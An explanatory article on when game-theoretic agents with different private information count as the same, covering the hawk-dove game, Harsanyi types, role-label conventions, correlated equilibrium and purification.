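# Strategic equivalence of agents with different private information

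## Payoffs, observations and three meanings of "the same agent"

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A recurring problem in the field is that agents who want the same things and follow the same rule can act differently because they have observed different things. A driver approaching a narrow bridge will carry on if she has seen the oncoming car brake, but slow down if she hasn't. For such agents, strategic equivalence is the question of when a difference in private information changes neither how they act nor how others should treat them. The question matters in practice whenever people examine an agent in one setting and rely on it in another, as developers do when they test AI systems before release.

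### The hawk-dove game

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and payoffs. A payoff is a number assigned to a player for each combination of actions, and it is higher for results the player prefers. A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, so nobody gains by changing alone. A player who chooses between actions at random, with fixed probabilities, follows a mixed strategy.

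Rationalizability is a weaker requirement, because players' beliefs about each other need not be correct. We first delete every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the others. We then repeat the deletion, allowing only beliefs about the actions that remain, until no more actions can be deleted. The actions left are rationalizable.

The standard example comes from biology. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), Maynard Smith and Price asked why animals of one species so rarely fight to the death. Many male snakes, for example, wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer do not attack a rival that turns its flank. Maynard Smith and Price suspected that this restraint benefits the individual, rather than the species as was then accepted. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, with 60 points for winning and a loss of 100 for serious injury.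 Against a "Hawk", which always fights on until one side is hurt or retreats, another Hawk averaged -19.5 points and a "Mouse", which flees at the first dangerous blow, averaged +19.5, so a population of Hawks would not last.

They test whether a strategy would last by checking whether it is evolutionarily stable, which roughly means that once most of a population has adopted it, no rare mutant strategy does better. Formally, strategy I is stable if, for every alternative J, either J earns less against I than I earns against itself, or the two earn the same against I and I earns more against J than J earns against itself.

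Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, cut the contest down to two actions. A hawk escalates until it is hurt or the opponent retreats. A dove displays, and retreats if the opponent escalates. Winning is worth V and injury costs C. Two hawks each have an even chance of the prize and of the injury, so each expects (V - C)/2. Two doves each expect V/2. With V = 6 and C = 8 the payoffs to the row player are these:

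| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | -1 | 6 |
| Dove | 0 | 3 |

Hawk is the best reply to dove (6 against 3) and dove is the best reply to hawk (0 against -1), so both actions are rationalizable. This depends on the loss from injury being greater than the value of the prize. At C = 4, two hawks would earn 1 each, so hawk would earn more than dove against either action, and only hawk would survive the deletion of dominated actions.

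Now suppose that the two players are in identical positions and use the same mixed strategy, playing hawk with probability p. Against this opponent, a hawk expects a payoff of -p + 6(1 - p), or 6 - 7p, and a dove expects 3(1 - p), or 3 - 3p. A player will randomize only if the two payoffs are equal, which gives p = 3/4. In general, the probability is V/C, as long as V is less than C.

Each player then expects a payoff of 0.75. Both play hawk in 9 of 16 encounters, exactly one does in 6, and neither does in 1. The payoff is low because fights reduce the players' combined payoff by an average of 4.5 points per encounter. Two doves would share the full prize of 6, getting 3 each. The mixture is nevertheless stable. A mutant that plays hawk with some other probability q earns just as much against the established population, but against another mutant it earns 4(3/4 - q)² less than a member of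 the established population would.

The game has two more Nash equilibria, in which one player is the hawk and the other the dove. Identical players following the same strategy cannot reach either one unless something distinguishes them, such as a role label based on who arrived first.

Maynard Smith and Parker point out that a mixed strategy can take two forms in nature, which bears on what "the same agent" could mean. Every animal may escalate with probability 3/4, or three quarters of the animals may always escalate while the rest never do. A stranger who meets a random member of either population faces escalation with probability 3/4, so the two populations pose the same problem, even though individual animals randomize only in the first.

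### Types, policies and information structures

So far both players know the whole table. If they don't, each player has to guess the other's payoffs, then the other's guesses about that player's payoffs, and so on without end. The economist John Harsanyi thought that this regress, which game theorists now call a belief hierarchy, had held back the study of such games. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) avoids working through it directly by adding a lottery at the start of the game.

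Harsanyi's example is two competing firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or how much the other has found out about its own. He replaces this with a game in which chance makes four draws before anyone moves. For each firm, one draw settles its costs and finances, and another settles how much it learns about its rival. Both firms know the odds of every combination, but each sees only its own two draws. From these it can work out the probabilities of its rival's draws. This is a Bayesian game, which opens with a lottery whose odds everyone knows and whose outcome each player sees only in part.

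A firm's type is what it learns from its own draws. More generally, a player's type is everything it privately knows or believes when it chooses, including its beliefs about the other players. In Harsanyi's usage, a type also includes private facts about the player's own payoffs, so a high-cost firm and a low-cost firm are different types. When payoffs are fixed, two types of the same player differ only in what they know or believe.

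A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation an agent might make. Harsanyi called this a "normalized strategy", a function from a player's possible types to its strategies. With two actions, hawk and dove, and two possible observations, there are four policies without randomization: always play hawk, always play dove, and the two that play hawk after one observation and dove after the other.

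Harsanyi also stated when his substitute game can replace the original. From a given player's point of view, the actions, possible types and payoff functions must be the same in both games, and each type's beliefs must equal the probabilities that follow from the lottery. He then postulated that the player will use the same decision rule in both games. Some collections of beliefs cannot be derived from any common lottery. When such a lottery exists, it is essentially unique, as Harsanyi (1968) showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*.

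A later way of writing the Bayesian game makes it easier to hold payoffs fixed while information varies. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) divide the game into two parts. The basic game contains the actions, the payoffs for every combination of actions and state of the world, and the prior, which is the probability of each state before anyone observes anything. The information structure is the rule for which signals each player receives in each state. Formally, it consists of a set of possible types for each player and a function from states to probabilities over combinations of types. An analyst can change either part without changing the other.

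The hawk-dove game shows what such a change does. Suppose the cost of injury is 4 or 12 with equal probability. The average is 8, so if neither player sees the cost, the expected payoffs are those in the table above. The example varies who sees the cost before choosing, and both players know who sees it. The prize, the actions and the odds stay the same.

| Who sees the cost | Play in the mixed equilibrium | Average payoff |
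|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both play hawk with probability 3/4 | 0.75 each |
| Both players | Both play hawk if the cost is 4, and hawk with probability 1/2 if it is 12 | 1.25 each |
| Only player 1 | Player 1 plays hawk if the cost is 4, and hawk with probability 2/3 if it is 12; player 2 plays hawk with probability 1/2 | 2.5 for player 1, 0.5 for player 2 |

When both players see the cost of injury, they fight slightly more often, in 10 of 16 encounters instead of 9. But more of the fights happen when that cost is low, and both players gain.

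The case in which only player 1 sees the cost takes a little more work. At a cost of 4 player 1 escalates whatever player 2 does. At a cost of 12 two hawks would lose 3 each, and player 1 is willing to randomize only if player 2 plays hawk exactly half the time. Player 2, who has to average over both costs, is willing to randomize only if player 1 plays hawk with probability 2/3 when the cost is 12. (As before, there are also equilibria in which player 2 always escalates or never does.)

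Player 2 still observes nothing, as when nobody saw the cost, and its payoffs have not changed. But because it now knows that its rival is better informed, its probability of playing hawk falls from 3/4 to 1/2, and its earnings fall from 0.75 to 0.5. What an agent has observed about the world is therefore not enough to predict what it will do, so the definition of a type has to include beliefs about the other players.

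### Three standards of sameness

Harsanyi reports a variant of his model, due to Reinhard Selten, in which each possible type is a separate player and a lottery decides which of them will take part. He regards the two versions as essentially equivalent. The mathematics does not determine whether the real unit is one agent with a rule for many situations or many agents with one situation each. Someone who calls two agents "the same" has to say what is supposed to match, and there are at least three possibilities.

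The agents may follow *the same policy*: they would act alike on every observation that either of them might make, including observations that never come. They may show *the same behaviour in equilibrium*: given what each actually gets to see, they choose the same actions with the same probabilities in each state of the world. Or they may be *interchangeable to others*: another player who learned that one had taken the other's place would have no reason to respond differently. ("Strategically equivalent games" is a different notion, which compares payoff tables and asks whether they have the same best replies, as in Tewolde (2021), *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*.)

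Two lines are enough to show that the same policy does not bring the same behaviour. Let a dealer give one player a red card and the other a blue one, and let both know that the colours always differ:

- Both players follow one policy: hawk on red, dove on blue.
- One player sees red and plays hawk; the other sees blue and plays dove.

This is an equilibrium, since switching would lower the hawk's payoff from 6 to 3 and the dove's from 0 to -1. The rule and the payoff function are the same for both players. The card distinguishes them, but it doesn't affect the payoffs from any combination of actions.

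Agents that behave the same way can also have different policies. Suppose one agent always plays hawk, another plays hawk on red and dove on blue, and both are dealt only red cards. Their records will match, and more red cards won't distinguish them, because their policies differ only on blue cards, which neither has seen.

Two opponents can be interchangeable to a player even if they behave differently, depending on what the player has to decide. For example, one opponent might play hawk with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.9. When nobody sees the cost, dove is the best reply to both, as it is to any opponent that plays hawk with probability above 3/4. A player who only has to choose a reply can therefore treat the two as the same.

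Researchers in artificial intelligence use a stricter form of this idea to save computation. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) deals with an agent that plans using many candidate models of another agent, each with its own beliefs. The method groups the models that lead to the same behaviour, keeps one from each group and gives it the group's total probability. The planner usually has far fewer models to track, and its solution is exactly the same.

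Behaviour has to match in each state, not only in overall frequency. In the earlier example, where an injury costs 4 or 12, consider two agents that each play hawk in 80 per cent of encounters. One cannot see the cost and plays hawk with probability 0.8 regardless. The other sees it, always plays hawk when the cost is 4, and plays hawk with probability 0.6 when the cost is 12. An opponent who cannot see the cost earns 0.6 by playing dove against either agent. Playing hawk earns that opponent 0.4 against the uninformed agent but 0.8 against the informed one, because the informed agent plays hawk more often when the cost is 4. The opponent's best reply is therefore dove against the uninformed agent and hawk against the informed one, even though both agents play hawk equally often overall.

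If two agents act alike in every state, and their choices are related in the same way to what the other players have seen, then nobody has a reason to treat them differently in a single encounter. Repeated encounters require more, because a player who expects to meet the same agent again has to consider how it would respond to moves that nobody has made yet. Those responses depend on the agent's policy as well as on its behaviour so far.

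## Role labels in the one-shot hawk-dove game

### The bourgeois rule

When two animals contest a territory, one has usually arrived first, which distinguishes the owner from the intruder. Suppose both know which is which, each is equally often the owner and the intruder, and ownership changes neither the value of the prize nor the odds in a fight. The label is then payoff-irrelevant. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that "escalate if owner, retreat if intruder" is evolutionarily stable under these conditions, as long as the harm from injury exceeds the value of the prize. Biologists call this the bourgeois rule.

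In a population that follows the rule, every encounter pairs one hawk with one dove. The owner gets 6 and the intruder gets 0, so each animal averages 3 over the two roles, compared with 0.75 when there were no labels. Nobody fights. A mutant that meets members of this population can do no better:

| Mutant's policy | Payoff as owner | Payoff as intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois (no change) | 6 | 0 | 3 |
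| Always hawk | 6 | -1 | 2.5 |
| Hawk with probability 3/4 | 5.25 | -0.75 | 2.25 |
| Always dove | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Dove if owner, hawk if intruder | 3 | -1 | 1 |

The bourgeois rule is a strict equilibrium because every alternative does worse against it. Two animals that always play dove would also average 3, but a hawk could exploit them.

The old mixture, in which everyone plays hawk with probability 3/4, is still a Nash equilibrium once there are labels, but it is no longer stable. A bourgeois mutant earns 0.75 against members of that population, as any policy does. Bourgeois mutants spread because they average 3 against each other, whereas an ordinary member averages only 2.25 against them.

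The same calculation works for the opposite convention, in which owners retreat and intruders escalate, if we swap the two names in the table. We can't predict from the payoffs alone which convention a population will have, since that depends on where it started.

Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real difference between two animals has no effect at all on payoffs or fighting ability. They studied the pure case, where a label has no such effect, because if an irrelevant label can settle contests, owners can win even when their real advantage is too slight to explain it. A convention can even run against a real advantage. Suppose owners win more than half of all fights, with probability x, but the convention is for them to retreat. An owner who fights anyway expects 6x - 8(1 - x), which is negative if x is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Below that value the convention is stable,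 although the stronger animal always gives way. Maynard Smith and Parker called such rules paradoxical and thought them unlikely in nature but not impossible.

### Why stable rules do not randomize

The bourgeois rule is pure, meaning that it assigns one definite action to each role. Selten (1988), in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, a reprint of a 1980 paper, proved that every evolutionarily stable policy is pure in games where opponents always have different roles, even if players have incomplete information about their opponent's role.

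Geritz (2011) gives a proof in his lecture notes. Suppose owners in a stable population had a second action that did just as well as their usual one. A mutant that took this second action as owner and behaved normally as intruder would earn as much against ordinary members as anyone else. For the population to be stable, ordinary members would have to do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

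But when two mutants meet, only one of them is the owner. That owner faces an intruder who behaves normally, so its unusual action earns the same payoff as the usual one. The other mutant, as the intruder, does what an ordinary intruder would do. The mutants therefore do as well against each other as ordinary members do against them, and selection does not remove them. So a stable policy must give each role one action that is strictly better than every alternative. This excludes randomizing, which requires two equally good actions.

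With role labels, a mixture can break down in the hawk-dove game. Suppose everyone plays hawk with probability 3/4 in both roles, and a mutant appears that differs only in always playing hawk as owner. Against another mutant, it earns 0.75 as owner and -0.75 as intruder, the same as an ordinary member earns against a mutant. Mutants can therefore become more common by chance. As they do, intruders meet hawks more than three quarters of the time and do better to retreat, so the population moves towards the bourgeois rule. Without labels, mutants that played hawk too often also fought each other, which kept them rare. Role labels remove that check because two owners never meet.

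*Strictness and Evolutionary Stability* (Balkenborg, 1994) extended the link between strictness and stability from single policies to sets of policies, using a version of the contest in which each role is a separate agent. According to *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's*, the outcomes that payoff-irrelevant roles can make stable are exactly the strict and symmetric correlated equilibria of the game without roles. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution of private recommendations that each player does best to follow if the others follow theirs.

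### A label that only one player sees

Now suppose that player 1 learns whether it arrived first, while player 2 learns nothing. Player 1 can still make its behaviour depend on the label, for example by always playing hawk as owner and playing hawk with probability 1/2 as intruder. Player 2 doesn't see the label, so its expected payoff from each action depends only on player 1's overall probability of playing hawk, which is 3/4. If player 2 also plays hawk with probability 3/4, neither can gain by changing strategy, and both earn 0.75, as they did without the label.

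This is true of any game and any payoff-irrelevant label that only one player sees. Player 2's action is independent of the label, so player 1 faces the same odds whatever the label is. In equilibrium, every action player 1 takes after any label is a best reply to those odds, so its average behaviour across all labels is a best reply too. Player 2 is also playing a best reply to that average. Replacing player 1's rule with its average behaviour therefore gives a Nash equilibrium of the game without labels, in which every combination of actions has the same probability as before. Private information about payoffs, by contrast, can change behaviour, as it did for both players in the earlier example where only player 1 saw the cost of injury.

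If both players know that only one of them sees the label, however, this fact distinguishes them, and they could adopt the convention that the one who sees it plays hawk. The result, one hawk and one dove, was already a Nash equilibrium of the game without labels, but the convention gives otherwise identical players a way to reach it. It relies on their shared knowledge of who sees the label rather than on the label itself.

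Independent private labels don't help either. Suppose three quarters of animals are red and the rest blue, each knows only its own colour, and red animals play hawk while blue ones play dove. Each animal then faces a hawk with probability 3/4, whatever its own colour, so fights are as frequent as if every animal randomized, playing hawk with that probability.

In *Evolution in Symmetric Incomplete Information Games*, Amann and Possajennikov (2004) found that games with two types and two actions always have the same equilibria whether an animal keeps its colour for life or gets a new one before each encounter. The stability of these equilibria is also the same if payoffs don't depend on the opponent's type, which is true of any payoff-irrelevant label.

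Otherwise, stability can differ. In one of Amann and Possajennikov's examples, one type wants to match its opponent's action and the other wants to differ from it. In one equilibrium, both types choose each action half the time. If between a fifth and a third of the population want to differ, this equilibrium is stable when types are permanent, but can be unstable when every individual draws a new type each time. When types are redrawn, behaviour in the more common type evolves faster, because individuals have that type more often.

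### Labels that players misread

Real animals may sometimes misread their role labels. Suppose each player does so with probability e, independently of the other. The bourgeois rule works as intended when one player reads "owner" and the other reads "intruder". This happens if both are right or both are wrong, so its probability is m = (1 - e)² + e². Without errors m is 1, and if both players are guessing (e = 1/2) it is 1/2.

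A player who reads "intruder" expects its opponent to play hawk with probability m, so dove is a best reply only if m is at least V/C. A player who reads "owner" expects to meet a hawk with probability 1 - m, so hawk is a best reply only if 1 - m is at most V/C. The bourgeois rule is therefore an equilibrium only if m is at least the larger of V/C and 1 - V/C.

With V = 6 and C = 8, m has to be at least 3/4. Solving (1 - e)² + e² = 3/4 gives e = (1 - √(1/2))/2, so the rule breaks down if players misread their roles more than about 14.6 per cent of the time. For other injury costs, with the prize still worth 6, the limits are:

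| Cost of injury | V/C | Smallest m | Largest e | Who departs from the rule beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 14.6% | Players who read "intruder" start to fight |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | Nobody |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 14.6% | Players who read "owner" start to yield |
| 60 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.3% | Players who read "owner" start to yield |

The convention tolerates the most error when the loss from injury is twice the value of the prize. If the loss is smaller, an intruder has more reason to fight in the hope that its opponent has also read "intruder". If the loss is much larger, even a small chance that the opponent has also read "owner" makes fighting too risky for an owner.

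Past the limit, the convention breaks down gradually. Let C be 8 again and let players misread their roles 20 per cent of the time, so that m = 0.68. In the new equilibrium, players who read "owner" still always play hawk, and players who read "intruder" play hawk with probability 0.22. The average payoff is about 1.73. Players would average 2.36 if they all followed the bourgeois rule, but then each player who read "intruder" would gain by playing hawk. As e approaches 50 per cent, the equilibrium average falls towards the 0.75 that players earn without labels.

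This equilibrium is stable even though it involves randomizing. Selten's proof doesn't apply because it relied on opponents never being in the same position, and here both players can read "intruder". A mutant that fights too often after that reading will sometimes meet another mutant doing the same. These meetings, which perfect labels would prevent, select against the mutant.

Following a cue can remain stable at higher error rates if the cue predicts who would win a fight. In an example by Maynard Smith and Parker, animals are large or small, and a large animal always beats a small one. Each contestant judges whether its opponent is larger, smaller or the same size, and is wrong a third of the time. It is still stable to escalate against an opponent that looks smaller and retreat from one that looks larger, for any injury cost C between about a fifth of the prize's value V and 18 times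 V. With V = 6 and C = 8, their formula gives a probability of 0.6 for escalating against an apparent equal. An animal that thinks it is larger would probably win a fight, so it has a reason to follow the cue even when it isn't sure that its opponent will, whereas a payoff-irrelevant label is worth following only because others follow it.

### Unequal play in the war of attrition

Players with two actions can use a role label to choose between only two conventions, but there may be infinitely many conventions when players choose how long to hold out. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, studied a contest in which the animal that holds out longer takes the prize, and both animals' payoffs fall as the contest goes on. Each animal knows what the prize is worth to itself but not to its opponent. The animals belong to two visibly different classes, such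 as two colours, and this difference does not affect payoffs.

In the worked example, both classes have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, in units of time cost. In one equilibrium, animals ignore the classes, and an animal with value v gives up at time -v - ln(1 - v), which is about 0.19 for a value of 0.5 and 1.40 for a value of 0.9. Every positive number r also gives an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, if a class 1 animal with value y₁ and a class 2 animal with value y₂ give up at the same moment, then y₁/(1 - y₁) is r times y₂/(1 - y₂).

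Setting r = 1 gives the equal treatment just described. At r = 9, a class 2 animal that values the prize at 0.5 holds out as long as a class 1 animal that values it at 0.9. Class 2 then wins about 82 per cent of contests, although its members don't value the prize more than class 1 members do. Nalebuff and Riley suggest that this could explain pecking orders, including occasional serious challenges from lower-ranked animals.

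Each of these equilibria is strict, as in hawk-dove. The extreme case, in which one class always yields at once and the other would never yield, is a Nash equilibrium but not a stable one. Because the aggressive class never has to persist, a mutant that would give up after a while does just as well as an animal that never would. Parker and Rubenstein make a similar point about ownership conventions in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*. They call what an animal does when it fights its "reserve strategy", and found that a convention is stable only if this strategy is damaging enough. Yet animals in a population that follows the convention normally never use their reserve strategy, so an observer has no chance to see some of the actions on which the convention depends.

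Nalebuff and Riley also note that most of these equilibria disappear if there is a small probability that an animal becomes enraged and never gives in. All ordinary animals must then give up by some finite time, and those with the highest possible value must do so at the same time in both classes. When the two classes are otherwise alike, only r = 1 meets this condition, so the label no longer affects behaviour even though the animals can still see it.

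### Ownership in the field

The bourgeois rule became a standard explanation of why territory holders usually beat intruders. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, objected that the value of winning and the cost of losing depend on which rule the population follows. Payoffs in biology stand for numbers of offspring, so the cost of fighting and losing is the number of future offspring an animal would have had by retreating.

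In a species where only territory owners breed, territories last a long time and vacant ones are rare, an animal without a territory will probably never breed if everyone respects ownership. It therefore has almost nothing to lose by fighting and much to gain, because a winner would keep the territory for a long time. The value of the prize, V, rises and the harm from injury, C, falls towards zero, which violates the condition that C must exceed V. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It can arise from any label that leaves some individuals permanently in the losing role. Adult size is such a label, since the smallest adult will always be the smallest. A rule that favours older animals is safer, because young animals that survive will later be favoured themselves.

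The objection doesn't affect the hawk-dove calculation, in which V and C are given, but it restricts the calculation to contests that matter little to an animal's lifetime success. Grafen's example of a contest that might qualify is between speckled wood butterflies over patches of sunlight on the woodland floor. In a 1978 study, N. B. Davies reported that the resident always wins. A sunlit patch may disappear within two hours while others form elsewhere, so an intruder that retreats may soon find another. Some mating probably also takes place away from the patches. None of the three conditions for the desperado effect holds, so the bourgeois rule could be stable.

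Grafen nevertheless questioned whether the butterflies were settling disputes, because an intruder that knew it would have to retreat would have no reason to approach. He suggested that intruders are looking for empty patches and leave when they find an owner. If they could see from further away that a patch was occupied, they would never intrude.

In species with long-lasting territories, animals without one may also make short trips to find the weakest owner before fighting it in earnest. An observer would see many intruders leave quickly and very few fights, much as if the animals respected ownership. A high rate of victories by residents therefore can't establish that animals follow the bourgeois rule. Whether they follow it depends on what an intruder would do if it knew the patch was occupied and still had something to gain by fighting.

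### Two copies of one program

The players so far have had conflicting interests, since each would rather be the hawk. A 2010 thought experiment by Wei Dai removes this conflict, but the players still need to act differently. Someone copies a program, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if they choose different letters, and neither gets anything otherwise.

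The copies have the same code and the same goal. They have four deterministic policies. "Always A" and "always B" earn nothing, while "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" each earn $10 per copy. A program that ignored its number could do no better than toss a coin, which would earn $5 on average.

Dai used the example to correct his own updateless decision theory, which concerns how an agent should choose when other parts of the world, such as copies or predictors, depend on its decision procedure. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) states both versions formally. In the first, the program reads its input, estimates how well things would go if it returned each possible output, and returns the best one. In the second, it evaluates every complete policy before using its input, then selects the best policy and looks up what it prescribes for that input.

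The first version can fail here. If neither copy has a view about what the other will do, A and B look equally good to both. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing. In the second version, the two policies that earn $10 also tie, but alphabetical order selects "A on 1, B on 2" in both copies because they carry out the same calculation. Each copy then applies that policy to its own number, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

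The first version doesn't have to fail, because McAllister's statement doesn't specify where the program's probabilities come from. If copy 1 is already confident that a copy with the number 2 would choose B, it will choose A. However, whoever gave the program that confidence has in effect already chosen between the two successful policies.

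## Correlated private signals and private randomness

When an owner and an intruder read their role labels correctly, each knows exactly what the other has seen. Signals can also be related more loosely, so that each player's signal is only a clue to the other's. Robert Aumann introduced an equilibrium concept for such signals in 1974. In some games, these signals let both players earn more than they could with any label that everyone can see.

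### Recommendations that players want to follow

Suppose a mediator picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only its own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if obeying the mediator is a best reply for each player when the others obey.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, wrote this condition as a set of inequalities, often called obedience constraints. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to player 1 and b to player 2, and let u(a, b) be player 1's payoff from those actions. For every recommendation a and every alternative a′, adding up over all of player 2's actions b must give

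Σ p(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0.

The term in square brackets is what player 1 gains by obeying if player 2 has been told b. The sum weights each gain by its probability, so player 1 must not lose on average by obeying. Player 2 has matching constraints. All the constraints are linear in the probabilities, which makes correlated equilibria easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

Aumann's example is the game of chicken, which resembles hawk-dove. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

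| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Dove | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Each action is again the best reply to the other. But two doves earn a total of 12 here, while a hawk and a dove earn 9, so making one player the hawk to settle the contest loses them a total of 3 compared with both playing dove.

In the mixed equilibrium, each player plays hawk with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. If a public coin toss decides who will be the hawk, each expects 4.5. No public signal can raise the players' average payoff above 14/3. Once everyone has seen the same signal, they must play some Nash equilibrium of the game, so a public signal can only mix the payoffs of those equilibria.

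A partly private signal can do better. Let someone draw one of three cards, A, B or C, with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the card is A, and plays hawk if it is. Player 2 learns only whether it is C, and plays hawk if it is. Otherwise they play dove. Each outcome except the crash between two hawks then has probability 1/3, and each player averages (7 + 6 + 2)/3 = 5. Both obedience constraints hold:

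- A player whose signal means "hawk" knows that the other will play dove. Hawk pays 7 and dove would pay 6.
- A player whose signal means "dove" thinks the other is equally likely to play hawk or dove. Dove pays (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and hawk would pay (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5.

The second constraint depends on privacy. If the card is B and player 1 finds out that player 2 will also play dove, player 1 will switch to hawk and get 7 instead of 6. The players can both get 6 only because neither can rule out that the other will play hawk.

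The mediator can recommend dove to both players more often than this, up to half the time. At that limit, each of the two hawk-dove outcomes has probability 1/4, a player told to play dove expects 14/3 from either action, and the average payoff is 5.25. If the mediator recommended dove to both players more than half the time, a player told to play dove would do better by playing hawk.

A player can even benefit from having less information. In a three-player game that Aumann describes, players 1 and 2 try to match each other's actions. Player 3 has a safe option that gives all three players 2 whenever the others match. It can instead bet on which action they will both choose. A correct bet gives player 3 a payoff of 3 and the others nothing, and a wrong bet gives player 3 nothing. If players 1 and 2 coordinate by flipping a coin that player 3 cannot see, a bet gives player 3 only 1.5 on average,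 so it takes the safe option and everyone gets 2. If player 3 saw the coin, it would bet, and the arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium. Without correlation, no equilibrium gives any player more than 1.

### Why a mediator cannot raise the total in hawk-dove

In the running hawk-dove game, the players' combined payoff is V = 6 without a fight and V − C = −2 with one. No signal can raise the combined payoff above V, and clear role labels already reach this limit because they prevent every fight.

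*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a survey named after Aumann's 1974 paper, discusses this special case, in which two doves together earn exactly as much as a hawk and a dove. Many correlated equilibria then tie for the highest total payoff. With our numbers, a mediator can recommend dove to both players in up to 1/7 of encounters. Above that, a player told "dove" would rather fight. Recommending dove to both makes the results of single encounters a little less unequal, but each player's average payoff is still 3.

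Signals can also leave both players worse off than having none. Suppose the mediator recommends hawk to both players 60 per cent of the time, and hawk to one and dove to the other the rest of the time. A player told to play dove knows that its opponent was told to play hawk, so it obeys. A player told to play hawk faces another hawk with probability 3/4, which makes the two actions equally good, so it has no reason to disobey. Each player averages 0.6, compared with 0.75 in the mixed equilibrium. This is the lowest average in any correlated equilibrium of the game.

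### Which details of a signal matter

In Aumann's original definition, players could learn more than a recommended action. He later showed that this extra detail makes no new patterns of behaviour possible. Suppose a player has several detailed signals that all lead it to play hawk. Since hawk is a best reply after each signal, it is still a best reply if the player learns only that one of those signals has occurred. An analyst who wants to know what the players will do can therefore reduce each player's information to a recommended action.

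Adding detail, by contrast, can destroy an equilibrium, as it does in chicken when a player learns the other's recommendation. In other games, extra detail makes no difference. Aumann gives the example of three players who each choose 0 or 1, and who all win if the sum is odd. In one equilibrium, each tosses a coin in private. Player 2 might also see player 1's coin, clearly or through a noisy channel. Aumann treats all three cases as equivalent for practical purposes, because the extra information never leads anyone to change their action. As long as player 3 is tossing a coin, player 2 cannot improve its odds by knowing what player 1 will do.

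The mediator isn't essential either. Suppose players share a prior, receive any private information, and always choose an action that maximizes their expected payoff given what they know. Aumann proved that their actions then follow the probabilities of some correlated equilibrium. Conversely, any correlated equilibrium can arise from some arrangement of private information. For fixed payoffs, the obedience constraints therefore describe everything that payoff-irrelevant information could lead such players to do.

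In the running hawk-dove game, this means that fights can occur in between 0 and 60 per cent of encounters, depending on what the players observe. An observer who knew only the payoffs could not predict the rate more precisely. But if fights broke out in 70 per cent of encounters over the long run, private information alone could not explain it. The observer would have to conclude that the payoffs were different, that the players did not share a prior, or that they were not choosing best replies.

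The assumption of a common prior is important because the theory rules out very little without it. Aumann gives an example of a zero-sum game in which optimal play gives the first player 1. If the players have different priors, both can expect to win 3, because each believes it has a two-thirds chance of winning 9 and a one-third chance of losing 9.

### Independent signals and hidden reasons

At the other extreme, the players' private signals are independent. A player then learns nothing from a recommendation about what the other has heard. The obedience constraints require only that every action a player might be told to take is a best reply to the other's overall action probabilities, which is the definition of a mixed Nash equilibrium. The red and blue animals in the earlier example, each of which knew only its own colour, were in this position.

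Mixed equilibria have long puzzled game theorists because a player who is indifferent between its actions has no reason to use the exact odds that the equilibrium requires. Aumann also finds it hard to believe that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip. In 1973 Harsanyi offered an explanation without coin flips, in which each player's payoffs have a small, private disturbance. Game theorists call this explanation purification.

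Suppose that playing hawk gives each player an extra payoff of εt, where ε is small and the same for both players. Each player's t is drawn independently and is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. A player sees its own t before choosing, but not its opponent's. We might think of t as how aggressive an animal feels that day.

If the opponent plays hawk with probability q, hawk pays 6 − 7q + εt and dove pays 3 − 3q. Hawk is better whenever t is above (4q − 3)/ε. Each player therefore follows a cutoff rule: play hawk if t is above some value t*, and dove if it is below. When both players use the same cutoff, the probability of meeting a hawk is q = (1 − t*)/2. Solving the two equations together gives

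t* = −1/(2 + ε) and q = (3 + ε)/(4 + 2ε).

| Largest disturbance (ε) | Cutoff (t*) | Probability of hawk (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | -0.476 | 0.738 |
| 0.01 | -0.498 | 0.749 |
| Approaching 0 | -0.5 | 0.75 |

As the disturbances shrink, the frequency of hawks approaches 3/4, its value in the original mixed equilibrium. Yet no player randomizes, and each strictly prefers its action unless its t falls exactly on the cutoff. Harsanyi proved that the mixed equilibria of almost all games can arise in this way. The exceptions include equilibria in which a player uses an action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, since the slightest uncertainty can make the player abandon it.

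The disturbances must also be independent. Otherwise a player's own t would give it information about its opponent's action, as the cards do in the chicken example.

Both players here have the same cutoff rule and almost the same payoffs, but in about 3 encounters out of 8 one plays hawk and the other dove. An outsider who sees only their actions cannot distinguish them from players who toss a weighted coin, but one who also saw t could predict every move. For an opponent who can't see t and meets them only once, the coin-tosser and the rule-follower are interchangeable, even though only the coin-tosser's policy randomizes.

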